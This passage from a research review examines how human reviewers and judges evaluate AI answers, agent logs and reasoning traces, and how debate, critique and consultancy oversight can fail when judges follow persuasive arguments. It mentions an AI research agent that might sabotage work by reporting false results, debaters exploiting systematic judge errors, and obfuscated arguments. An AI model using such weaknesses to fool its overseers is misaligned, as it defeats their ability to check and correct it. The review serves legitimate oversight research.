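The explanations made the online group feel that they understood the model better. But when participants answered eight multiple-choice questions predicting the model's output, the online group got 2.66 right on average and the supervised group 2.85, compared with 1.86 for guessing. Participants had learned something, but less than their ratings implied. On the scale they had learned to use, a 4 meant knowing the relative importance of the facts about a borrower.

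Writing an explanation clearly lowered participants' ratings of their own understanding only in the supervised group. That group spent 10.9 minutes on the explanation, compared with 6.7 minutes for the online group. The online participants barely changed their ratings until they saw their test results, and then rated their understanding lower than they had before seeing any explanations.

This study is stronger evidence than a change in ratings alone because the test results show how little participants could do with what they thought they knew. But participants were learning how a model behaves across many loans, while a reviewer has to decide whether one argument is right. Reviewers also seldom find out so quickly how well they did. The reviewer of the login change learns about the phone app three weeks later, and might never learn of a fault that nobody reports.

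### How much I understand, and who did the work

Suppose a colleague asks the reviewer two questions: "How well do you understand why expired logins are refused?" and "How do you know that no other function reads the table?" The illusion of explanatory depth affects the answer to the first, and source confusion affects the answer to the second.

A reviewer can make either mistake without the other. One reviewer might say they understand a function very well because the agent explained it clearly, and that they took the agent's word about the other functions. If they then couldn't explain how the function works, they overestimated their understanding, but they know where their verdict came from. Another reviewer might have worked on the login system for years and be able to draw every part of it that the agent described. They judge their understanding correctly but wrongly believe they ran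 a search.

The chatbot experiment shows that the illusion doesn't depend on forgetting the source. Students in the chatbot group had just asked ChatGPT for the explanations, so they knew where they came from, and their ratings still fell the most. The search studies are closer to source confusion, because participants mistook information they could look up for their own knowledge. But nobody asked them whether they had checked that information.

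The illusion could still lead to source confusion, in four steps:

1. The agent's argument is clear, so the reviewer overestimates how well they understand the login system.
2. Because they feel they understand it, they don't look for other functions that read the table.
3. When somebody asks how they know the change is safe, they rely on this feeling of understanding.
4. They take the feeling as a sign that they must have checked.

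The first step has the best support, from the chatbot experiment and from the lenders whose ratings rose when they saw explanations. Evidence for the second is mixed. Wilson cites research suggesting that people who think they understand a subject may decline expert advice. But when Elsayed and Verheyen's students lowered their ratings of how well they understood ChatGPT, their willingness to submit its text as their own work did not change. People may therefore act the same way whether or not they believe they understand, particularly when they have other reasons for what they do. For example, a reviewer with a dozen changes to approve has an obvious reason not to search.

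No known experiment tests whether people who overestimate their understanding of an argument are also more likely to say they checked it when they did not. The nearest evidence is the 1988 study of people who translated or summarised unfamiliar ideas, but nobody asked them whether they had verified anything.

The third step could also stop the process, because a reviewer who tries to explain how they know something may discover that they can't. Results from Chromik and colleagues' two groups suggest that this depends on how hard the reviewer tries. The supervised participants became less confident when they wrote out how the model worked, while most of those working alone wrote their explanations and stayed as confident as before.

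## How people judge answers when they can read the model's reasoning

In most studies of explanatory depth, participants rated how well they understood something but didn't have to judge whether an answer was right. Several research groups have recently asked people to make that judgment about a model's answers, which they showed with some form of reasoning. The researchers knew which answers were wrong, so they could measure how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones.

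### Problems that people could not solve themselves

A *reasoning trace* is the intermediate text that a model produces before its answer. Some models show users the whole trace, while those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show something closer to a summary. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether either version helps people recognise wrong answers. They recruited people who had finished secondary school and showed each of them eight science and maths problems from a very competitive entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Each problem came with an answer from the model DeepSeek R1, and half of the answers were wrong. Few participants could have solved the problems, so they had to judge the answers largely by what they read. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct verdict.

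Each of the five groups of 25 people saw something different alongside the answers. The last column gives the likelihood ratio, the first rate divided by the second.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.1 |
| The full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.4 |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.3 |
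| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.3 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.4 |

People who read the full trace accepted more right answers than people who saw only the answer, but about the same share of wrong ones. In the abstract, however, Palod and colleagues call traces "persuasive but not informative" and write that they increase acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. That description fits the one-sided arguments better, since people who read those accepted more of both right and wrong answers. People who read the full trace gave the correct verdict about 60% of the time, as often as people who read arguments both for and against the answer, though Palod and colleagues write that only the arguments for and against improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

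Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the true rate at which trace readers accept them could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 63%. Traces might make people accept somewhat more wrong answers, although the study doesn't show that they do.

Even the best of these verdicts would add little evidence that an answer is right. If a model is right 75% of the time, as in the earlier example, approval from someone who had read the trace would raise the chance that an answer is right to 81%. Approval from someone who had seen only the answer would raise it to 77%, while the independent check in that example raised it to 93%.

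People who can't solve a problem may still notice that the working looks confused, which would help them if wrong answers come with more confused traces. After each verdict, participants said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. For the group that read full traces, the published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
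|---|---|---|
| Found the trace helpful | 55 of 62 (89%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| Did not find it helpful | 20 of 38 (53%) | 11 of 49 (22%) |

When people felt that the trace had helped them understand, they accepted nearly every answer, so their approval was almost no evidence that an answer was correct. The illusion of explanatory depth would lead us to expect something like this. But people were asked whether the trace had helped after they had judged the answer, and some may have called it helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

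Some participants said at the start that they knew the answer to a problem, and they wrote it down before seeing the model's. Comparing the two answers is an independent check. Among those who then saw only the model's answer, 80% of verdicts were correct, compared with 64% among those who also saw the full trace. Both groups were small and self-selected, so the difference could be due to chance. It may also be that a persuasive trace led people to abandon a check they had already made.

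People who saw arguments both for and against an answer accepted the fewest wrong answers. Palod and colleagues found a statistically clear difference only between this group and the readers of one-sided arguments, who had 1.7 times the odds of accepting a wrong answer. The arguments against were not always specific. For an integral that DeepSeek R1 had solved correctly, they listed mistakes that somebody might make, such as misapplying a symmetry rule, without finding one in the solution. The group that saw both sides also accepted more right answers than the group that saw no arguments, so general caution from reading such lists cannot be the only reason it accepted fewer wrong ones.

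### An explanation or the original text

Reviewers can often look at the material that an answer came from. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, compared giving reviewers this material with giving them a model's explanation instead. Their 162 participants checked facts, such as where a study took place and what it found, that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One wrong answer, for an article about Scotland, gave the location as Alberta, Canada.

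One group could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that a search program ranked closest to the answer. The third read a model's explanation. The researchers told this group that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had actually asked the model to justify the answers, although it sometimes explained the error in a wrong answer instead. The acceptance rates below are calculated from the overall rates that Irons and colleagues published.

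| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Confidence in the verdict (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Seconds per correct verdict | 46 | 33 | 25 |

Overall accuracy shows little of this difference. The three groups gave the correct verdict 86%, 83% and 81% of the time. These scores are close partly because someone who accepted every answer would still be right about 70% of the time. Of the answers that people accepted after reading an explanation, about 79% were right, compared with 91% of those they accepted after reading the passages. A manager who looked only at overall accuracy and speed would miss this gap and might well choose the AI explanations.

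The passages came from the article itself, so they could contradict the answer. This made reading them an independent check, but a limited one, because the search program had used the answer to choose them. This group rejected more right answers, perhaps because the passages left out what people needed to confirm them. When an answer summarised several parts of an article, people judged it more accurately with the full article than with the AI explanation.

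People in the explanation group could not see the article, so they could only follow the model's argument or find fault with it. But they were as confident as people who had the whole article. A supervisor who asked all three groups how sure they were could not tell from their answers which groups had been able to check anything.

These participants were members of the public who did not need the data. Irons and colleagues suggest that professional curators might be less willing to accept a model's explanation.

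### Reviewing an agent's work

The reviewer of the login change has more to read than a short explanation, because an agent also leaves a record of what it did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of how people review such records, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, searches the web and carries out tasks in a browser. One task was to add a pizza to an online basket, and one participant asked for side dishes too. The agent's log listed three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket held only two.

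The second study compared several ways to summarise the record. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. One participant objected to depending on the agent's sources: "We can only validate by the path they go through."

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built an interface around the list and linked each requirement to the relevant screenshots and text. A green tick marked every requirement the agent reported meeting, even when the agent was mistaken. For the login change, such a list would have shown a tick beside "only one function reads the table".

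In the third study, participants judged four outputs with the new interface and four with the old one, and half of the outputs were wrong. They could search the web. Correct verdicts rose from 35 of 48 with the old interface to 37 of 48 with the new one. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong outputs with either interface, so the small gain came entirely from rejecting two fewer correct ones. They found errors faster with the new interface, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271.

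The biggest change was in how confident people were when they accepted a wrong output. Their average rating was 3.6 out of 7 with the old interface and 4.8 with the new one. Each average comes from only 11 verdicts, so the size of the increase is very uncertain.

Participants often checked a calculation, or whether a screenshot matched the text, but missed an error elsewhere. Checking one part may have made them more confident about the rest, and this can happen more often when an interface has more to click on.

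People sometimes prefer a presentation that helps them less. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats for presenting a model's reasoning. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or divided the problem into parts, but simpler step-by-step traces better supported verification. With the formats they preferred, participants reported more errors in correct reasoning, and they expressed high trust in the reasoning but showed little willingness to verify it. In the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, however, people on average liked the list of requirements best and also found the most errors with it.

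### When the reviewer is another model

Companies that can't read everything their agents produce may have another model review it. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested five models as reviewers and found that a detailed trace made some of them too suspicious.

The models reviewed restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks. In one, a user wanted a French restaurant in Nashville with low prices, good food and good service. The reviewing model received the recommendation, some details of each restaurant and excerpts from customer reviews. Whenever a recommendation was wrong, one of the excerpts revealed the problem. The researchers varied only the trace and whether each excerpt named the restaurant it described.

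Without the restaurant names, the models wrongly rejected 39% of correct recommendations when they saw no trace and 60% when they saw a detailed one. They caught at least 99% of the errors either way. Most of the increase in wrongful rejections came from three open-weight models, while two Anthropic models changed much less. Adding the names reduced wrongful rejections considerably, but for the three open-weight models the rate still rose with the detail of the trace.

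In about 60% of the wrongful rejections without names, the reviewing model's stated reason was that it couldn't tell which restaurant an excerpt described. Chen and colleagues suggest that a longer trace contains more claims for the reviewing model to confirm, and that some models treat a claim as false if they can't confirm it. A person who reads "I checked the prices" may instead see no need to check them.

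The participants in the exam study could not check the answers, while these models were always given the decisive evidence, so the difference in results is not enough to conclude that people are gullible and models suspicious. People who could open the full news article are a closer comparison, and they accepted about a quarter of the wrong answers. But their task was different, and Chen and colleagues did not ask any people to review the restaurant recommendations.

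When a reviewer approves 40% of right answers and almost no wrong ones, its approval is excellent evidence that an answer is right, but it sends the other 60% of right answers back to people who have no time for them.

### Following an assistant and feeling surer

Other experiments let people work on a problem with an assistant instead of asking them to review its answer. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting a model's answer with little scrutiny instead of relying on one's own intuition and deliberation. Their three experiments, with 1,372 people in total, used seven puzzles in which a tempting answer is wrong. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

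Participants could consult a chatbot whenever they liked. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when set to be wrong, even though they consulted it only about half the time.

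Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%. Some of this increase was justified, because accuracy also rose, to about 51% of puzzles solved, but confidence rose about twice as much. Confidence was not clearly lower among people who had received more wrong answers. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence after every puzzle and were about equally confident whether the chatbot was right or wrong.

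In the first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong gave its answer 80% of the time. This figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones that people tend to give anyway. The group without a chatbot got 54% of the puzzles wrong. Someone who had already settled on the same wrong answer before asking the chatbot would count as having followed it.

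In the third experiment, people overrode the chatbot's wrong answers more often when they earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. These participants overrode 42% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20% among participants without payment or feedback.

Confidence rose most when people had almost no way to check an answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose a model that got almost all of these questions wrong, although some stronger models often got most of them right. Participants could always decline to answer.

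In an experiment without payment for accuracy, access to the model's advice had these effects:

- The share of questions that people declined to answer fell from 17% to 1%.
- The share they answered correctly fell from 28% to 10%.
- Their average confidence rating rose from 29.6 to 75.9.

Thinking harder doesn't help people who can't remember a uniform, so their extra confidence must have come from the model's answer. In a later experiment, participants saw the advice without asking for it, and they still almost stopped declining to answer. When participants gained or lost ten cents per answer, they asked for advice slightly less often and answered 17% of the questions correctly.

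### Estimating one's own score

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, tested whether seeing a model's reasoning helps people judge how well they have done with its help. Fernandes and colleagues had earlier used similar problems to study how AI help can improve people's results while making them worse at assessing those results. In the new study, 559 participants worked on ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools, and had to consult a chatbot at least once for each problem. On its own, the chatbot got five of the ten right.

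| | Answer only | Summary and answer | Full trace, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 6.2 | 6.1 | 5.5 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.9 | 8.1 | 7.9 |
| Overestimate | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

People in all three groups overestimated their scores, and their estimates barely correlated with their actual scores. Seeing a summary made people trust the chatbot more but didn't improve their results. The group that saw full traces solved fewer problems than the others but thought they had done just as well.

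The lower score is hard to attribute to the trace itself. The full traces came from gpt-oss-20b, an open model, while the other two groups used GPT-5. The two models answered the ten problems equally well, but GPT-5 may have been better at answering follow-up questions. The full-trace group also had to press a button to see the model's final answer. Fernandes and colleagues intended this to make people form their own view first, but even if it did, the group still scored lower.

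People could have overestimated their scores without taking credit for the model's work, because the question asked how many problems they had solved "using the AI". Someone who copied every answer and believed that the model was right 80% of the time would estimate eight. That person would have overestimated the model's accuracy while knowing that the model had done the reasoning.

### What people said about how they decided

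Source confusion and ordinary reliance can produce the same results in these experiments. Suppose two of Palod and colleagues' participants read the trace for a wrong answer to an integral. One thinks, "I can't do this, but the model probably can." The other follows each substitution, agrees with it, and believes they have worked out the integral themselves. Both accept the answer and rate their confidence at 6 out of 7. Only the second has mistaken the model's argument for their own check, but the experimenters would have recorded the same responses from both.

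The exam study provides some evidence for the first part of source confusion, that a verdict depended on the model's argument. Palod and colleagues chose problems that people could not solve and assigned the explanations at random, so differences between the groups must come from what people read. This shows that some verdicts depended on the explanation, but not which ones. As for what people believed about their verdicts, the researchers asked how confident they were, how far they trusted the system and whether the reasoning had helped, but none of these questions distinguishes the two participants.

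Irons and colleagues also measured confidence and trust. People who read the AI explanations trusted them no more than the other groups trusted the article or the passages, but they trusted the AI that had produced the answers considerably more than the other groups did. Perhaps they had absorbed the explanations and come to see the answers as plainly correct. Or they may have concluded that the AI must be good because a second AI kept approving its answers, which would be ordinary reliance.

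The evidence for cognitive surrender is ambiguous in the same way. Shaw and Nave write that people may come to believe that the AI's reasoning is their own, but their measure counts every case in which someone consulted the chatbot and gave its wrong answer. It doesn't distinguish people who knowingly trusted the chatbot from people who thought they had solved the puzzle themselves. People who trusted AI more were also more likely to follow its wrong answers. This fits deliberate reliance but doesn't rule out confusion, since people who trust AI may also absorb its arguments more readily. In the film experiments, too, people could have been confident because they believed the model, without imagining that they remembered the uniform.

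Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues came closest to asking what reviewers based their verdicts on, because they had participants write why they thought an output was right or wrong. In their second study, participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process was "reasonable." In the third, one participant said of the assumptions listed on the screen, "The assumptions make sense to me as well." This comment describes a dependent check fairly accurately, though the participant may have thought that finding the assumptions sensible was a way of testing them.

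Fernandes and colleagues asked people to describe how they had used the chatbot over the whole task. Among those who saw full traces, 35% said it was their main source of answers, and another 31% said its reasoning had guided them. One person in the second group wrote that it "guided me step by step". Fernandes and colleagues think that people like this felt they had reasoned through the problem when in practice they had trusted the model. They may be right, but this participant openly credited the chatbot with the guidance.

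Another 21% (29% with summaries) wrote that they had first formed their own answer and then compared it with the model's. If source confusion occurred, this group probably includes some of the people affected, because they would sincerely describe their work as independent. Others in the group must have done what they described, but a description of the whole task isn't enough to tell which people did.

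A questionnaire in the same study weakly suggests that people overstate how much they check. Participants rated how far they planned, monitored and evaluated their own thinking while working with AI. Those with higher ratings overestimated their scores slightly more (a correlation of 0.18) and were more confident in their individual answers. If the ratings were accurate, these people should have judged their scores better. The correlation accounts for only about 3% of the variation in overestimates, and it would also appear if some people rate themselves highly on everything.

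## What debate, critique and consultancy require of the human judge

The people in these experiments usually had one answer to judge and one explanation of it. Debate, critique and consultancy use models to help the judge in different ways, but in all three a person must still decide what is true. If the judge only follows a model's argument but believes they checked it themselves, the method provides less oversight than its users think.

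### The step that remains for the judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models through debate. Two models each give an answer and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the model that gave the most true and useful information, and one model's win is the other's loss. The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

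"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which Alice and Bob debate where somebody should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side gives up because it doesn't expect to change the judge's mind again, not when the judge feels ready to decide. A judge might have felt sure of Bali before anybody mentioned the passport.

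Strong debaters should narrow a large question to a small one that the judge can settle. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below 2^30 (a little over a billion). The judge can't count them, so Alice must also state how many lie in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then divides that half in the same way. After 30 rounds a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

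Irving and colleagues also prove a result about ideal debates, in which the judge is a procedure H that takes the question q and the debaters' statements and returns yes or no. In a two-statement debate, Alice wins if she can find a statement x such that H(q, x, y) returns yes for every reply y that Bob could make. With more rounds, perfect play can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. The proof lets them choose an H that tests what the debaters say. If H returned yes to whatever sounded best, Alice could win with a statement that sounded better than any reply Bob could make.

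A debate about the login change would narrow to whether the phone app's function exists. A judge who opens the file to find out makes an independent check. If the judge instead believes the debater who says the function exists, they pick the right side, but through a dependent check.

In critique, the judge must decide whether a flaw the model points out is real. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticise summaries of stories and articles, and treated writing a critique and judging its validity as separate tasks. They assume that judging is easier, just as it is easier to confirm a bug than to find one. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique said that the setting was a video game. The story ends by naming the game, so a reader can confirm the critique in seconds. The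 judge can't accept every critique, because the model produced one whenever asked, even if the answer was perfect.

Consultancy doesn't narrow the question, so the judge has to evaluate the whole answer. In the usual experiment, the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed with the consultant would score 50%. In open consultancy, such a judge would get the same score as the model.

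### What the debate safety case assumes about human errors

A *safety case* gives the reasoning and evidence for believing a system is safe to use in a particular way. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes what such a case would need for an agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The developer would train the agent through debate and keep training it while it was in use. Models that imitate human judges would decide the debates, typically by ruling only on the last sub-question.

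Buhl and colleagues assume that judges' random errors average out over training, so only systematic errors matter. Suppose a judge picks the wrong side in 20% of debates. If these mistakes are random, honest answers still win 80% of the time and training favours honesty. But if they all come from one kind of argument that always fools the judge, a debater can learn to use it every time.

Buhl and colleagues suggest estimating systematic errors by running trial debates on questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems. They acknowledge that the results may not carry over to questions whose answers nobody can verify, and that nobody yet knows how low the error rate would have to be. They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure, and say that the overall argument is not strong with current techniques.

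A judge who follows persuasive arguments makes systematic errors, because the errors depend on what the models write. The judge may also believe they evaluated the arguments independently. In a trial with known answers, that belief makes no difference, because the developer compares the verdicts with the truth. It matters more when there is no known answer and the developer has to rely on what judges say about how they decided.

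### The argument premise by premise

The case for expecting source confusion to weaken these methods goes as follows:

1. The method needs the judge's own evaluation at some step.
2. By then, the judge has read a model's argument about that step.
3. Judges cannot always tell their own evaluation from the model's argument.
4. People who use the verdict count it as independent of the argument.
5. They therefore think the verdict is more reliable than it is.

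The conclusion also requires that judges sometimes follow the argument instead of evaluating it. If they do, people could overrate the verdict even if every judge knew which they had done, as long as nobody asked. Source confusion makes this harder to correct because asking the judge no longer helps.

The three methods differ in how much they rely on the judge's own evaluation. Consultancy relies on it for everything, while an ideal debate needs it for only one small claim. Critique falls in between, but the judge may also depend on the critic for which flaws to consider. In experiments by Saunders and colleagues, people who had the model's critiques reported about 150 flaws for every 100 that people found alone, but only about 50 of the 150 were their own. They may have searched just as much, since they had no need to write down flaws that were already in the model's critiques. But Saunders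 and colleagues also found signs that large models can detect flaws that they do not mention, and a judge who stops searching will miss those.

All three methods show the judge an argument before the verdict. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, add that a model may influence the judge even before the method begins, if the judge knows or can guess what the model would answer. They call this an *implicit consultancy effect*. For example, a highly capable model is usually right, so someone asked to judge whether it is telling the truth about its own goals may already expect that it is.

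Whether people count the verdict as independent depends on how they use it. A researcher who tests a method on questions with known answers measures how often the judges are right, and that accuracy rate already reflects any dependence. The premise that they do is more plausible when a company has a model's answer to a new question and a human verdict that agrees with it, and treats the two as separate reasons to believe the answer.

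No known oversight experiment has asked judges where their verdicts came from. The evidence that they can't always tell is indirect and comes from research on memory for ideas and actions. Oversight experiments show how often judges accept wrong arguments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. In the consultancy sessions, people gave their opinion, questioned a consultant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o over three rounds, and then judged again.

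The consultant changed the judge's mind in 71 of the 140 sessions where it was wrong and the judge had started out right, and in 62 of the 83 where it was right and the judge had started out wrong. Across all sessions, judges ended up accepting 84% of the consultant's right positions and 63% of its wrong ones, so their agreement was weak evidence that the consultant was right.

### Questioning the model

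Recchia and colleagues studied open consultancy, which is closer to ordinary review. In their first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Without outside sources, participants estimated how likely each answer was, questioned a GPT-3.5 chatbot, and then revised their estimates. The researchers chose the questions so that the model, when asked directly, answered three of each person's four correctly.

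Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's answer. They were right on 72 of the 192 questions the model got wrong, which implies that they were right on about 82% of the others. The answers they accepted were therefore right about 80% of the time, compared with 75% for all the model's answers. This gain is close to the one in the earlier example of a reviewer who only follows most arguments.

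Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which participants were right and the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model supported the right answer this time, so participants may have just followed it. In another 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced together its answers to different questions, or both. Asking the same question again in a new conversation is an independent check because the model may answer differently, but it can't reveal an error that the model repeats every time.

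Half the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation began. They scored 73%, against 69% for the others, but this difference could easily be due to chance. They also moved less towards the model's original answer, and they were clearly more accurate than the others when that answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this last comparison, so it needs to be replicated.

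An earlier experiment gave more hopeful results. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people who used a chatbot to answer questions about general knowledge and long stories did better than either people or the model alone. The instructions for the stories recommended independent checks, such as searching the text for any quotation the chatbot gave. They also warned that the chatbot tended not to contradict itself, and advised people to restart the conversation to clear its earlier mistakes.

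Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and suggest a simpler explanation for part of the success. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. On the general-knowledge questions, people sent the chatbot an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered wrongly. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If questioning the model had caused the improvement, we might expect longer conversations to go with right answers.

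A person who answers the questions they know and copies the model on the rest can score higher than either would alone, without anybody evaluating an argument. Suppose a model is right on 70 of 100 questions. A person knows the answers to 30 of them, and the model gets only 15 of those right. The person answers those 30 and copies the model on the other 70, where it gets 55 right, for a combined score of 85. The advantage over the model disappears once the model knows everything that the person does.

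The reanalysis doesn't prove that people used this strategy, because harder questions may have led to both longer conversations and more errors. For the questions about stories, conversation length had no clear relationship with accuracy, so something else must explain the improvement there.

### Twenty minutes of research

For their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in Britain, who worked through 48 questions over several weeks. The subjects were much the same as before, with surgery as the medical topic. For each question, participants did the following:

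1. They set a slider to show how likely each of the two answers was.
2. They read GPT-4's answer and argument, and set the slider again. They knew that the AI was right most of the time but not always, and it was in fact right on 75% of the questions.
3. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and set the slider a last time.

About half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had suggested for checking its own answer. The suggestions did not help, as people who received them were right 73% of the time and the others 74%. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to be useful to a non-expert.

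Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer and also scored 73% on average. The best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, and the worst two scored 50% and 58%. The group is too small to show that people do better without an AI answer, but on average the main participants gained little or nothing from seeing one.

After their research, people in both groups were more confident in the AI's answer than when they had just read it, even when that answer was wrong. This also happened among the 39 people who took part later and earned $15 for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues show the rise in confidence in graphs but don't give figures for its size. The research still helped somewhat, because participants moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones.

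Recchia and colleagues blame confirmation bias, suggesting that participants became surer of the AI's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims. In one question, participants had to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." GPT-4 argued that one translation used the word for crying and the other used the word for screaming. A participant who looks up both words has independently checked the vocabulary but not the grammar.

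The instructions could have encouraged this, because anybody in the first wave of 67 people who felt finished before the 20 minutes were up had to spend the remaining time checking claims in the AI's answer. Suppose a wrong argument makes five claims, four of them true. Somebody who checks two at random will miss the false one 60% of the time, and if they started out 75% confident, they should then be 83% confident. In the other 40% of cases, they find the false claim and should reject the argument. Their average confidence in such arguments should therefore fall to about 50%, so partial checking alone can't explain an average rise. Participants must have given their findings too much weight, overlooked evidence against the answer, or found sources that were themselves misleading.

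Source confusion would produce the same rise, and the slider can't distinguish the two causes any better than the confidence ratings in the exam study could. One participant may have become surer of a wrong answer after reading only pages that agreed with the AI, and be able to say which ones. Another may have found little, reread the AI's explanation of the grammar several times, and now believe they worked it out from a dictionary. A third may have reached the same wrong answer from a misleading website without seeing the AI's argument.

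Participants recorded their screens, and many also wrote short summaries of their reasoning. Comparing the recordings with the summaries could show whether anyone claimed to have done a search they hadn't. Recchia and colleagues instead used recordings to train a model on the research of the two best performers, but this did not make the model's answers more accurate.

### Narrowing the dispute

Defenders of debate can reply that it eventually leaves the judge with a step so small that following the argument differs little from evaluating it. Once the dispute comes down to whether one number is prime, the judge can do the division and will get the same result whoever suggested the number. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) likewise describes debate as eventually reaching a claim that is easy to verify.

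This is a good reply when the dispute ends in such a claim and the judge actually checks it. The login change might meet the first condition, since it comes down to one function in one file, but other questions may not. Buhl and colleagues worry that some truths rest on experience with many examples and are hard to defend step by step. A debater might also use a term in different senses in different parts of an argument, and a judge who sees only the last part would not notice.

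Another difficulty is the *obfuscated argument*, a false argument whose flaw neither debater can find with the computing power it has, which leaves the judge no small claim to check. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates in which the honest side needs far fewer steps than the original proposal assumed. Such results make it more plausible that an honest debater could win, but they don't ensure that the human judge will check the evidence.

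### Hearing both sides

Another reply is that a judge can't adopt two opposed arguments at once, so a judge who would have followed a single argument to its end has to choose. One debater will also usually point out what the other leaves out.

Early experiments gave this some support. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) compared debate with consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Judges reached more accurate verdicts with debate. Khan and colleagues (2024) found the same in a similar comparison in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The advantage is less clear when the debaters have no hidden text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) note that in a later study with models as judges, debate did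 not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

Carro and colleagues tested human judges without hidden texts. The judges read about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and each judged one debate or consultancy by Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows their results beside those of Rahman and colleagues, who also ran debates about COVID-19.

| Experiment | Method | Right before | Right after |
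|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped in both experiments and consultancy did not. Carro and colleagues' results are less decisive than they look, because their debate group happened to start well below chance. The final percentages correspond to 53 of 92 people after debate and 39 of 80 after consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance. In the larger experiment on COVID-19, debate was particularly good at protecting judges who were already right. Among people with mainstream views, a right answer became a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions but only 8.6% of debate sessions.

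After debate, judges' confidence was also a better guide to their accuracy. Carro and colleagues found that 61.3% of people who had read a debate were right, compared with 75.0% of roughly the most confident quarter. Rahman and colleagues found that among people with mainstream views who stayed wrong, consultancy raised confidence about twice as much as debate did. So judges who have heard both sides have some sense of when they are right, though a quarter of the most confident were still wrong.

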